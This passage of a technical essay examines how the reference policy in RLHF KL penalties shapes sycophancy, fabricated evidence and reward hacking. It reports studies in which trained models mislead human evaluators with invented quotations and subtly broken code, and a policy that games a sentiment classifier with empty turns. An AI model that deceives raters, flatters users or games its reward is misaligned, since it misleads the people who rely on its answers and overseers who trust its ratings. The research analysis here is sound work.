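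Their explanation separates two quantities that a simple count combines: the margin, in log odds, by which a model prefers its own answer to the suggested one, and the amount by which the suggestion reduces that margin. The answer changes only if the reduction is larger than the margin. If a suggestion reduces the margin by 1.5 in two models, one that began with a margin of 1 changes its answer, and one that began with a margin of 5 does not. Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied the typical margin by between 2 and 20.

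They also found that every pretrained model moved towards the suggested answer, and moved further if the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Much of this shift was not deference, since merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the effect of the professor's endorsement. In the pretrained models, a professor's or user's opinion added only about 1 to the log odds beyond the effect of a mention, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

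When the user instead objected after an answer, replying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models that could follow the format dropped at most a fifth of their correct answers in nearly every group of questions. The released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those they had given with the highest confidence. So the models already deferred to claims in the prompt before post-training, but their tendency to give in to a bare objection came mostly from post-training.

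Yang and colleagues' results fit the first half of that conclusion better than the second. They compared the pretrained and released versions of three open models on three tests. The figures are percentages of sycophantic responses before and after all post-training.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer after rebuttals | 65.9 → 42.6 | 78.4 → 67.9 | 59.0 → 45.7 |
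| Agrees with the user's stated opinion (50 is neutral) | 71.4 → 91.7 | 71.6 → 93.5 | 72.1 → 93.5 |
| Validates the user, avoids direct advice or accepts a doubtful premise | 41.2 → 74.5 | 52.9 → 86.8 | 47.5 → 74.0 |

The pretrained models were moderately sycophantic on opinions and personal advice, and post-training made them more so. They were more sycophantic than the released models on rebuttals, which conflicts with Yao and colleagues' finding. The way the rebuttals were written may explain some of this. Another language model wrote them, and they escalated from a simple objection to arguments and citations, which gave the model apparent reasons to change its answer.

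Instability may account for more of the measured sycophancy. A pretrained model can change its answer for no particular reason, and a test that counts changes will count this as sycophancy. To control for this, Huang and Cai wrote a verdict on a moral question as the assistant's reply, had the user respond with either an opposing opinion or a neutral remark, and asked for the verdict again. In an early version of OLMo-3 7B, the verdict changed 46% of the time after the neutral remark alone.

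Even after subtracting such changes, Huang and Cai found yielding before post-training in most of the 30 lineages they studied, each a training path from a pretrained model to a released one. In the finished pretrained OLMo-3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the rate of reversals by 54 percentage points. Most of this effect appeared within 2,000 training steps, when it rose from 24 to 59 points just as the developers introduced instruction data into the last part of pretraining. In Apertus v1 8B, the effect stayed fairly low through pretraining and rose at supervised fine-tuning.

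These results make "the pretrained model" a less definite choice than it sounds. Developers train many recent models on questions, instructions and the output of other assistants before the stage they call fine-tuning. A developer who wants a reference that only predicts human text may need a checkpoint from before that data was added, and should find out what the later data contained.

Huang and Cai also found that models can inherit particular weaknesses from the pretrained model. They measured how much a pretrained model's behaviour under pressure helps predict which questions the final model will yield on, beyond what its unpressured answers already predict. For the six models they examined most closely after supervised and preference training, this information reduced the prediction error on the opinion test by at most 15%. For five OLMo-3 models trained by reinforcement learning alone,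 it reduced the error by between 33% and 94%. At least some of these reinforcement learning runs rewarded mathematics or code, so the result shows that such training can leave existing weaknesses in place, but not what training on approval would do to them.

If the pretrained reference agreed with the user's stated opinion 72% of the time on every prompt, as it did on average in the sycophancy tests, a policy that always agreed would diverge from it by only 0.33 nats. A policy that always gave in to a bare objection would diverge by 1.6 nats if the reference gave in 20% of the time, and by 4.6 nats if it gave in 1% of the time. A KL penalty toward a pretrained reference would thus do almost nothing to discourage echoing the user's politics, and somewhat more to discourage abandoning correct answers as soon as the user objects. None of these tests covers invented evidence or targeted persuasion,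 so a developer would have to measure those separately.

### A close imitation can still permit what people never do

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL penalty could fail even if all the training text came from people who would never manipulate anyone, because the reference policy is only a prediction of what those people would do.

Three policies are involved: the trusted people, the reference that imitates them, and the policy that reinforcement learning produces. Imitation training makes KL(trusted || reference) small, and the KL penalty keeps KL(policy || reference) small. The developer wants KL(policy || trusted) to be small, but the other two don't ensure this because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Ordinary distances do obey it, so two towns that are each within a mile of a third are within two miles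 of each other.

Cohen and colleagues prove this with a single yes-or-no action. The trusted people never take it. The reference and the policy both take it with probability ε/2, where ε is any small number. Then

KL(policy || reference) = 0,
KL(trusted || reference) = −log(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε,
KL(policy || trusted) = infinity.

With ε = 0.02, the reference takes the forbidden action once in a hundred times, yet the imitation is off by only 0.01 nats. Imitation training does little to correct such a small error. This example is mild because the policy also takes the action only once in a hundred times. But if the action earns enough reward, training can make the policy take it every time with a KL penalty of only 4.6 nats, whereas a penalty measured from the trusted people themselves would be infinite.

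### Why simple behaviour stays cheap

The triangle inequality shows only that a gap is possible, but Cohen and colleagues' main theorem gives a reason to expect one, even if the reference is the best predictor imaginable.

Cohen and colleagues consider a long history of actions and observations in which trusted people took all the early actions. The reference uses Solomonoff induction to predict what those people would do next. This method considers every pattern of behaviour a computer program could generate and gives each program a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive. No computer can carry this out, and Cohen and colleagues use it as an idealisation of careful, open-minded prediction.

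For any program that predicts the trusted people well and any event E that has never happened, there is a second program that behaves exactly like the first until E happens, and from then on searches for and takes actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. The second program is longer by the Δ bits needed to describe the event, the reward function, the search procedure and one number that the search requires.

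Since E has never happened, both programs have made identical predictions about everything in the data. No evidence favours the original, however much of it there is, and the altered program keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. The same is true of every program the predictor considers. When E finally happens, at least 2^−Δ of the predictor's total weight is therefore on programs that now seek reward, and so, for any sequence of actions,

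reference probability ≥ 2^−Δ × probability under the reward-seeking policy.

Taking logarithms gives

KL(reward-seeking policy || reference) ≤ Δ log 2,

or about 0.69 nats per bit. (The paper's own bound is about twice as loose, which doesn't affect the argument.) How the trusted people behave does not enter into it, and neither does the number of actions still to come. The policy incurs the cost of switching once, and the new behaviour then continues at no further cost. Under a penalty, the switch is worthwhile if it gains more than β × Δ log 2 in total reward.

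More data barely helps, because the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex only very slowly as the history grows. Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem is about high reward, and it applies to harm only if we assume that the highest rewards come from bad behaviour. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that seizes control of its own reward. In preference fine-tuning, the equivalent would be a model that deceives raters in a way no trusted person ever did, and earns higher ratings than it would for honest work.

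The theorem also doesn't justify replacing KL with another measure. Cohen and colleagues examined a limit on total variation distance, which caps the total probability that can move. Under that limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the reference copies the trusted people perfectly. KL at least prevents the fine-tuned policy from taking actions to which the reference gives zero probability. Cohen and colleagues instead propose changing the reference by lowering the probability of any action that some plausible model of the trusted people would rule out.

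### From ideal prediction to real networks

The size of Δ is one reason for doubt. A program that can plan well enough to earn near-maximal reward might take 1,000 bits even in a compact language, which would make the bound 693 nats. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 to 10 nats per response, equivalent to about 9 to 14 bits. The true KL divergence could be lower than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

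How much this matters depends on how long an episode lasts. Cohen and colleagues imagine an agent with one uninterrupted lifetime. Over 100,000 actions, a one-time KL divergence of 693 nats averages 0.007 nats per action, which would be hard to notice. A chatbot and its reference policy normally start each conversation with no memory of the last one, so the chatbot would incur the full 693 nats again every time. The theorem is therefore more worrying for agents that work for days on one task than for assistants that answer a single question.

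Real language models also don't weigh programs by length. Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't establish that a network would give an altered program a weight close to the one the ideal predictor gives it. A network could assign almost no probability to people suddenly changing their habits after a new event. It could also make cruder mistakes than the ideal predictor and assign too much probability to many kinds of inhuman behaviour.

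Some parts of the argument carry over to language models more easily than others. Networks certainly give some probability to actions that people in the training data never took, and reinforcement learning can amplify any action that has some probability. Simple patterns are plausibly especially hard to rule out, since a pretrained model that has just seen a line repeated five times will usually predict a sixth. The least certain part is the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. This is true almost by construction in the theorem, because "search for the actions with the highest reward" is a short instruction, but a language model's weights need not contain any such search.

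The argument counts against the hope that a pretrained reference would at least prevent methods of deception that no human has tried. We don't need it to doubt that the reference would prevent familiar kinds of manipulation, because the people who wrote the web were never a trusted policy in this sense.

### The teacher who stopped talking

To test whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The pretrained version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, generated the student's lines and served as the reference policy. The teacher's policy took the model's internal activations as input. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

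Cohen and colleagues had trouble with a fixed KL penalty. Either the teacher found a strategy whose reward far exceeded the penalty, or they raised the penalty and the teacher learned nothing. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a set divergence over a whole conversation, and trained it with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty turns. The student then usually replied with empty turns too, which the classifier scored at a neutral 0.5. Because empty turns use so few tokens, many of these rewards fit into one conversation. The teacher even switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more. With 10 nats, the teacher could not make the conversation completely silent, but it used nearly all of its budget to get partway there.

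Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. The first silent turns were improbable under the reference, but once the transcript contained several of them, more silence became likely under the reference too, and continuing added almost no divergence. This is the same one-time divergence as in the theorem. In longer conversations, the divergence per token was lower, but the 10-nat teacher was silent just as often and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence of an episode rather than the average per token, which is only 0.04 nats when 10 nats are spread over 256 tokens.

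The trained teachers were worse at teaching than the pretrained model. Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts, and it rated the pretrained model's better in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher and 88.7% with the 20-nat teacher. They also doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent while a student says things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat teacher was more than 10 nats away from the people who wrote the training text, though it stayed within 10 nats of the model that imitates them. They did not measure how often real teachers do this, so the gap is based on their judgement.

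According to Cohen and colleagues, the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can redirect an imitative model towards a simple behaviour for a small initial penalty, but not that policies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple, because silence is simple regardless of its reward. They say that both the pretrained model and the training were too weak to test the theory directly, and that the outcome was bad but not catastrophic.

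The experiment was also limited to one model and one reward, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because it had learned too little. They did not try a different reference, so we can't tell whether an SFT model would have increased the KL penalty for silence. Silence also exploits a crude classifier, and a human rater would have marked it down immediately, so the result is more relevant to how the KL penalty accumulates than to how a policy might mislead people.

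That accumulation matters for manipulation in long conversations. Suppose a pretrained reference begins with a flattering reply once in a thousand times, but after one flattering reply it flatters again 90% of the time, because it is now predicting a flatterer. A policy that flattered in ten consecutive replies would diverge from the reference by 6.9 nats on the first reply and about 0.1 on each of the others, or 7.9 in total. If the reference's probability of flattery stayed at one in a thousand for every reply, the total would be 69 nats. A developer who measured the reference's flattery only in opening replies would therefore overestimate the KL penalty on a flattering conversation by a factor of almost nine.

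## Anchoring to a supervised fine-tuned model

The SFT model replaced the pretrained model as the usual reference within a few years of Ziegler and colleagues' first experiments. Stiennon and colleagues penalised divergence from a supervised summariser in *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), and Ouyang and colleagues did the same for a general assistant in 2022. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) describes using the SFT model as the de facto standard and names Anthropic's Claude as another large-scale example.

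A practical advantage of using the SFT model as the reference is that the policy starts as a copy of it, so the divergence is zero when preference training begins. A pretrained model rarely answers the question, so with a pretrained reference the policy would start with a large divergence and could reduce its penalty by answering less often. That would undo training for which the developer had paid for thousands of demonstrations.

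The SFT model is still the most common reference for training on human approval, though some recipes now drop the penalty. For example, Hugging Face's documentation for TRL, a popular training library, gives β = 0 for reproducing Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a 2025 method. Other developers keep the penalty but use a distilled model, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, as the reference. Cha and Cho regard this as a second de facto standard, which developers adopt because small models are cheaper to train and widely available.

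### What demonstrations make cheap

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate demonstrators, so it does little to correct a model that gives a small probability to things the demonstrators never do. An SFT model should therefore reproduce the demonstrators' common habits quite faithfully, but its rare behaviours depend on much weaker evidence.

The clearest benefit of an SFT reference is a larger KL penalty on text in the wrong format. Suppose that 99% of a pretrained model's continuations don't answer the question, and that fine-tuning reduces this to 1%. A policy that never answers would diverge by 0.01 nats from the pretrained model and by 4.6 nats from the SFT model. Fine-tuning also makes insults, spam and blatant sales pitches less likely if the demonstrators wrote none, so an SFT reference protects better against crude manipulation than a pretrained one.

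A supervised fine-tuned model also learns its demonstrators' habits. People who write model answers for a living tend to look things up first, then leave their earlier doubts out of the answer. If 80% of the demonstrations state their answer without qualification, a policy that always sounds certain diverges from a faithful imitation by only 0.22 nats. If half of them begin by agreeing with the user, a policy that always agrees diverges by 0.69 nats. Raters like these habits too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed responses that were assertive, sycophantic or long.

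Honest demonstrations can teach a model to fabricate quotations. A person who quotes a document has read it, but a model trained on such answers may learn only that good answers contain quotations. When it has no document to quote, it best imitates the demonstrators' style by inventing a quotation. If the SFT model does this on nine out of ten such prompts, a policy that always does it diverges from the SFT model by only 0.11 nats. Filtering out bad demonstrations wouldn't help, because the problem can arise even when all the demonstrations are good.

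Demonstrations also provide only limited evidence that a behaviour is rare. If the demonstrators behave in some way at a rate of 3/n, a sample of n demonstrations has about a 5% chance of containing no instance of it. A sample of 13,000 demonstrations, roughly the number of prompts behind InstructGPT's SFT model, could therefore miss a behaviour with a rate of one in 4,300, and a sample of 531 could miss one with a rate of one in 177. If the SFT model has these same rates, making the behaviour certain requires a KL divergence of 8.4 and 5.2 nats respectively. The model's actual rate may be lower or higher, because it also generalises from its other training, but the demonstrations alone don't justify assuming a lower rate.

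All of this applies only to prompts that resemble the demonstrations. If nobody demonstrated how to respond when a booking tool fails, or when a lonely user asks for the fourth time whether to quit a job, the SFT model's behaviour there depends on pretraining and on how the fine-tuning generalises. A developer has to measure whether the demonstrators' good behaviour extends to these cases.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

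Wen and colleagues' experiment is the best-known evidence of what preference training can do to an SFT model. They tested whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people when nobody intends it, and measured the effect on human evaluators.

They used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

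Wen and colleagues made their starting models by supervised fine-tuning, then trained them with PPO. For question answering, they fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B on 531 answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate. For programming, they fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder-7B on reference solutions to 2,148 problems.

For question answering, one reward model learned from people's judgements of arguments in the same task, and a more general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. For programming, people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests to check each program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This crude score had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

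The evaluators were 35 freelancers with close-reading experience and 10 students with Python experience. The freelancers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. All evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced an output. Each task used 250 questions. The table compares the SFT model's results with the trained model's.

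| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that evaluators approved | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row is the strongest evidence because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. The trained models' errors were more persuasive on the same questions, so a different mix of easy and hard questions can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on questions for both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the SFT model's.

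Both question-answering models invented evidence. The SFT model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer, and it sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. After PPO, the fabricated quotations and statistics supported the chosen answer, and the arguments were consistent. Since the SFT model already fabricated evidence, PPO only had to favour the fabrications that earned higher reward.

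Errors in the trained model's code were also harder to detect. Wrong programs from the SFT model usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the SFT model's, but it passed all of the evaluator's own tests. The trained model's code was also more tangled and had fewer helper functions, which made errors harder to find by reading.

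When Wen and colleagues ran a control that rewarded true correctness, accuracy rose and the evaluators' false approvals increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than PPO itself, caused most of the problem. They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activations. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the model from this experiment.

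Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the KL coefficient β or names the reference policy. The researchers used trlX, an open-source library whose PPO settings include an initial KL coefficient, so training probably included a KL penalty, most likely towards the SFT model. Without β, we can't tell how strong the penalty was. The experiment also didn't compare reference policies.

We can still calculate the minimum divergence that such a change requires. Evaluators judged both models' outputs in the same way, so the divergence between the models can't be smaller than the divergence between the verdicts. Raising approval of wrong answers from 41.0% to 65.1% therefore requires at least 0.12 nats, and the increases in the other two settings require at least 0.11 and 0.07. At β = 0.1, the penalty for each of these minimum divergences is about a hundredth of a point of reward. The real divergence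 was surely larger, since training changed the outputs in many other ways. But when the reference already persuades people of wrong answers 41% of the time, a KL penalty does little to discourage raising that rate.

### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the method Wen and colleagues presented as a standard RLHF pipeline was not one. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but think that faults in the code inflated the measured effect.

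They first ran the original code for question answering with the general reward model and reproduced the reported pattern, in which the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The SFT model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

The likely cause was that the code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the question, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. The reward model received only the question, the options and the argument, without the passage. When the policy lacks the information to find the answer and the reward model can't check it, the policy can improve its score only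 by arguing better.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both models. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts longer inputs, and they also had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with a fall from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on more than the missing text, though the experiment can't separate the effects of the new model and the new prompts.

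The rerun covered only one of the three settings and involved no human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. Chandna and colleagues also had to retune the learning rate and the KL penalty for the new model. They found a milder version of the fault in the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. In the LessWrong version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this fault explained most of the effect in programming.

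That version also includes a reply from Wen's team. They note that popular training libraries commonly shorten inputs, and say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to read a long document. They add that they did not reward deception directly, and they still describe it as unintended.

The critics are more convincing about the size of the effect. We can infer little from a 24-point increase in false approvals about a pipeline whose policy and reward model can both read the source. But the conditions are plausible, since raters often judge answers they can't check and models often lack the information to answer.

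The fault also suggests a risk in using an SFT model as the reference. In their summary of the training data, Wen and colleagues list only the question and the answer options as inputs for supervised fine-tuning. If the model saw little or none of the passage during SFT, it learned from people quoting text it could not see. The SFT model would then normally have fabricated quotations, and a KL penalty towards it would not have discouraged this.

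### How preference training amplifies agreement

Sycophancy, which researchers have measured more often than fabricated evidence, shows how the two stages of training combine. Preference training multiplies the reference policy's odds of agreeing with the user, so when the reference is an SFT model, the final odds depend on both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

Suppose that a pretrained model endorses a user's false belief 10% of the time and that fine-tuning on agreeable demonstrations raises this to 40%. If the reward for endorsing the belief is higher than the reward for not endorsing it by Δ = 2β, ideal training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e² ≈ 7.4. With the same raters and the same β, the endorsement rate would end at 45% if the pretrained model is the reference and at 83% if the SFT model is.

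Yang and colleagues' opinion test illustrates how little raters need to contribute. In three open models, they measured an increase in agreement from about 72% to 92–94%, which multiplied the odds of agreement by between 4.4 and 5.7. If preference training at β = 0.1 had caused all of this increase, the reward for agreement would have needed to be only 0.15 to 0.17 points higher than the reward for disagreement. On the usual scale for reward models, raters would then choose the agreeing answer about 54% of the time, which a developer reading the comparisons might not notice. If the agreement rates were the same on every prompt, the change would require a KL divergence of only 0.13 to 0.15 nats.

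This calculation assumes ideal training and the same gain for every question. It also attributes to preference training some agreement that supervised fine-tuning may have caused, as Huang and Cai's results suggest for Apertus v1 8B. For a model like that, the SFT reference is worse than the pretrained one for limiting this agreement.

However, the same three models abandoned correct answers under rebuttal less often after post-training than before. If supervised fine-tuning produced part of that improvement, an SFT reference would help preserve it. Developers therefore need to measure the SFT model itself, because comparing the pretrained and final models doesn't show which stage caused a change. None of these studies trained the same policy on the same preferences with two different references, an experiment that would show how much the choice of reference contributes to sycophancy.

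### When good answers are rare too

A developer might narrow the reference by fine-tuning it on a small set of demonstrations in one careful style. The KL penalty would then discourage rare misbehaviour more strongly, but it would do the same to every good response that the demonstrations leave out.

Cha and Cho study this problem in distilled references. They distinguish between a model's precision, roughly whether its outputs are plausible, and its recall, whether it covers everything the original distribution contains. Distillation tends to preserve precision but reduce recall. One way to distil starts by sharpening the larger model's distribution, for example by raising the weights of its different kinds of output to the power 1.25 and rescaling them. A nine-to-one ratio between two kinds of output then becomes almost sixteen to one. If the common kind is flattering and the rare kind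 is frank, distillation has made the reference worse before any rater is involved.

Cha and Cho expect a low-recall reference to interfere with training in two ways. First, the policy rarely samples the missing behaviour, so it seldom learns that the behaviour earns a high reward. In batches of 64 responses, a behaviour with a 5% probability appears about three times per batch, while one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears about once every 156 batches. Second, the KL penalty discourages the behaviour once it starts to become more common.

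They illustrate the second effect with a penalty that goes to infinity as the reference probability goes to zero. The penalty grows this way only if the policy already produces the response often, which it doesn't at the start of training, and real language models never assign a response zero probability. The penalty can still keep a rare behaviour from becoming common. In Cha and Cho's language model experiment, rewards reached about 8.5 and β was 0.7, so the reward could multiply a behaviour's odds by at most exp(12.1), or about 180,000. With ideal training, a behaviour that the reference produced less than once in 180,000 samples could not become the majority response, even if every alternative scored zero.

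In direct preference optimisation, the update for each pair of answers is proportional to σ(−z), where z is β times the amount by which the policy has shifted the log odds in favour of the better answer, compared with the reference. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so z starts at 0 and the factor σ(−z) at one half, however rare the better answer is. This contradicts Cha and Cho's argument that the factor is close to zero from the outset if the better answer is rare under the reference. But if the reference favours the worse answer by 10 nats, the policy has to shift by 10 nats to make the two equally likely, and by then the factor has fallen to 0.27 at β = 0.1 and to 0.0009 at β = 0.7. With a large β, the updates therefore shrink almost to zero before the better answer becomes as likely as the worse one.

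To test their account, Cha and Cho first used a toy problem in which the whole distribution is visible. The true distribution had eight clusters of points on a plane. They trained a broad model with six clusters on its samples, and a narrow model with three or four clusters learned from the broad one. The reward was highest at the centre of one chosen cluster. They then either trained the narrow model on the reward, or trained the broad model on the reward and distilled it into a narrow one, so that the final models were the same size.

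In the example shown, the two starting models were equally precise, but the narrow one gave real data points a log-probability about 0.95 nats lower on average. The broad model also produced more than twice as many samples in the region of highest reward as the narrow, three-cluster model. Over 20 random seeds, training the broad model first gave higher rewards and more consistent results in nearly every setting, with PPO and two other algorithms. Longer training did not overcome the narrow model's disadvantage. With a high β, the narrow model sometimes appeared to cover more of the true distribution, but only because it had stopped concentrating on the rewarded cluster.

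The language model version used three sizes of SmolLM2, a family of small open models. The pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter model represented the true distribution. A 360-million-parameter model learned from 10 million of its samples and served as the broad reference. A 135-million-parameter model learned from the 360-million one and served as the narrow reference. The reward was based on a text's probability under a third model. With PPO, training first and distilling afterwards gave better reward, precision and recall, averaged over three seeds. With direct preference optimisation, it gave better reward and precision but slightly lower recall.

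Several details weaken the support from this second experiment. The broad reference was almost three times as large as the narrow one, so capacity may explain part of the difference. Every text began from the same prompt, "The". The model that defined the reward was trained on samples concentrated on the most probable text, so the experiment rewarded typical writing and did not test whether training can recover a rare but valuable behaviour. In both experiments, each policy also started as a copy of its own reference, so the effect of the penalty can't be separated from that of the starting point. The toy problem is good evidence that missing behaviours are hard to recover, but how much this matters for a full-sized SFT model remains open.

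A narrow reference can make misleading answers more common, even when raters prefer honest ones. Suppose a model is asked something it doesn't know. It can bluff (1 point), answer vaguely (0 points), or admit that it doesn't know and suggest where to look (1.5 points). Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would choose the admission over the bluff 62% of the time. The demonstrators for the narrow reference took only questions they could answer, so the model trained on their demonstrations hardly ever admits ignorance. The broader demonstrations included some admissions.

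| Reference | Bluff | Vague | Admission | Admissions after training, β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 2% | 20% |
| Broader | 50% | 40% | 10% | 71% | 97% |

With the narrow reference, nearly all the remaining responses are bluffs. At β = 0.2, training raises bluffing from 60% to 98%, although the raters preferred an honest admission. The broader reference produces bluffs almost as often before training, but it gives the admission enough probability for the raters' preference to take effect.

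## Updating the reference during training

With the narrow reference in the last example, honest admissions stayed rare even though raters liked them best. A developer can weaken this effect by updating the reference during training, usually by replacing it with a copy of the current policy. The KL penalty then limits how much the policy changes between replacements, but not its total change over training.

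### When and how developers move it

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, add two update procedures to direct preference optimisation and call the result TR-DPO, after the "trust region" methods that search only near the current solution. In the hard update, the developer trains for τ steps, copies the policy's weights into the reference, and carries on. Gorbatovski and colleagues mostly used τ = 512 for Pythia, a family of small open models, and τ = 32 for Llama 3 8B. In the soft update, the reference changes after every step:

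new reference weights = α × policy weights + (1 − α) × old reference weights.

The soft update changes the reference quickly. With α at 0.6, the value used for Pythia, each step keeps 40% of the old reference, so only about 1% of the original weights remains after five steps. If the policy's weights move steadily, the reference trails them by less than one step.

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, with rewards that a program could check. They replaced the reference when scores on held-out problems fell or stopped rising, or when the KL divergence suddenly jumped, rather than on a fixed schedule. Each time, they also cleared the optimiser's internal state, which holds running averages of past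 gradients.

A fourth method keeps the original reference and adds a second one. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, penalise divergence from the initial model π_0 and from the current model π_t together. Writing w for the weight on the initial model, the penalty is

β × [ w × KL(π || π_0) + (1 − w) × KL(π || π_t) ].

He and colleagues prove that penalizing KL divergence from both the initial model π_0 and the current model π_t, with weights w and 1 − w and overall strength β, equals an ordinary penalty of strength β towards one blended reference, proportional to π_0^w × π_t^(1−w), apart from a constant. Each KL term is the average of log π minus the average log-probability under its reference. Because the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum is the average of log π minus the average of w log π_0 + (1 − w) log π_t, which is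 the logarithm of the blend before rescaling. If the initial model flatters 1% of the time, the current model flatters 50% of the time and the two are otherwise alike, a blend with equal weights flatters about 9% of the time.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, Elastic Reset, which periodically replaces the policy with a running average of its past weights and restarts that average from the initial model. Despite the similar name, Elastic Reset pulls the policy back towards its starting point, whereas a reference reset lets it move further away.

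### How resets divide β

Suppose that training solves each round perfectly and that the rewards stay the same. The best policy under a KL penalty is the reference reweighted by exp(r/β), so the first round gives

π_1(y) ∝ π_0(y) × exp( r(y)/β ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The developer then makes π_1 the reference, and the second round reweights it again:

π_2(y) ∝ π_1(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) ∝ π_0(y) × exp( 2r(y)/β ).

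After i rounds,

π_i(y) ∝ π_0(y) × exp( i × r(y)/β ) = π_0(y) × exp( r(y) / (β/i) ).

Training for i rounds at penalty strength β, with the reference reset between rounds, gives the same policy as training against the original reference at β/i with no resets. For example, five rounds at β = 0.3 end in the same place as one round at β = 0.06. Ackermann and colleagues and Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, derive this result. Ackermann and colleagues also compared those two settings in practice, with a reset every 200 steps. The proxy rewards were similar around step 1,200, when the two should match according to the formula.

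Each round adds Δ/β to the log odds of a given behaviour. If the original reference produces a kind of manipulation once in a million responses, with Δ = 1 and β = 0.2, each round multiplies the odds of that manipulation by e^5, or about 148.

| After round | Share of manipulative responses | Divergence from that round's reference | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.0006 nats | 0.0006 nats |
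| 2 | 2.2% | 0.09 nats | 0.19 nats |
| 3 | 77% | 2.4 nats | 10.0 nats |

The penalty seems to have worked after one round, and the behaviour is still uncommon after two. The behaviour becomes dominant in the third round, and a fourth would raise its frequency to 99.8%.

The divergences the developer records each round add up to about 2.5 nats, but the final policy is about 10.0 nats from the original reference. The penalty depends on the recorded divergences, so when the reference is reset each round, the penalties for all three rounds total only 0.5 points. If the penalty were measured from the original reference, the final policy would lose 2.0 points of reward for an approval gain of 0.77, and no optimiser would choose it.

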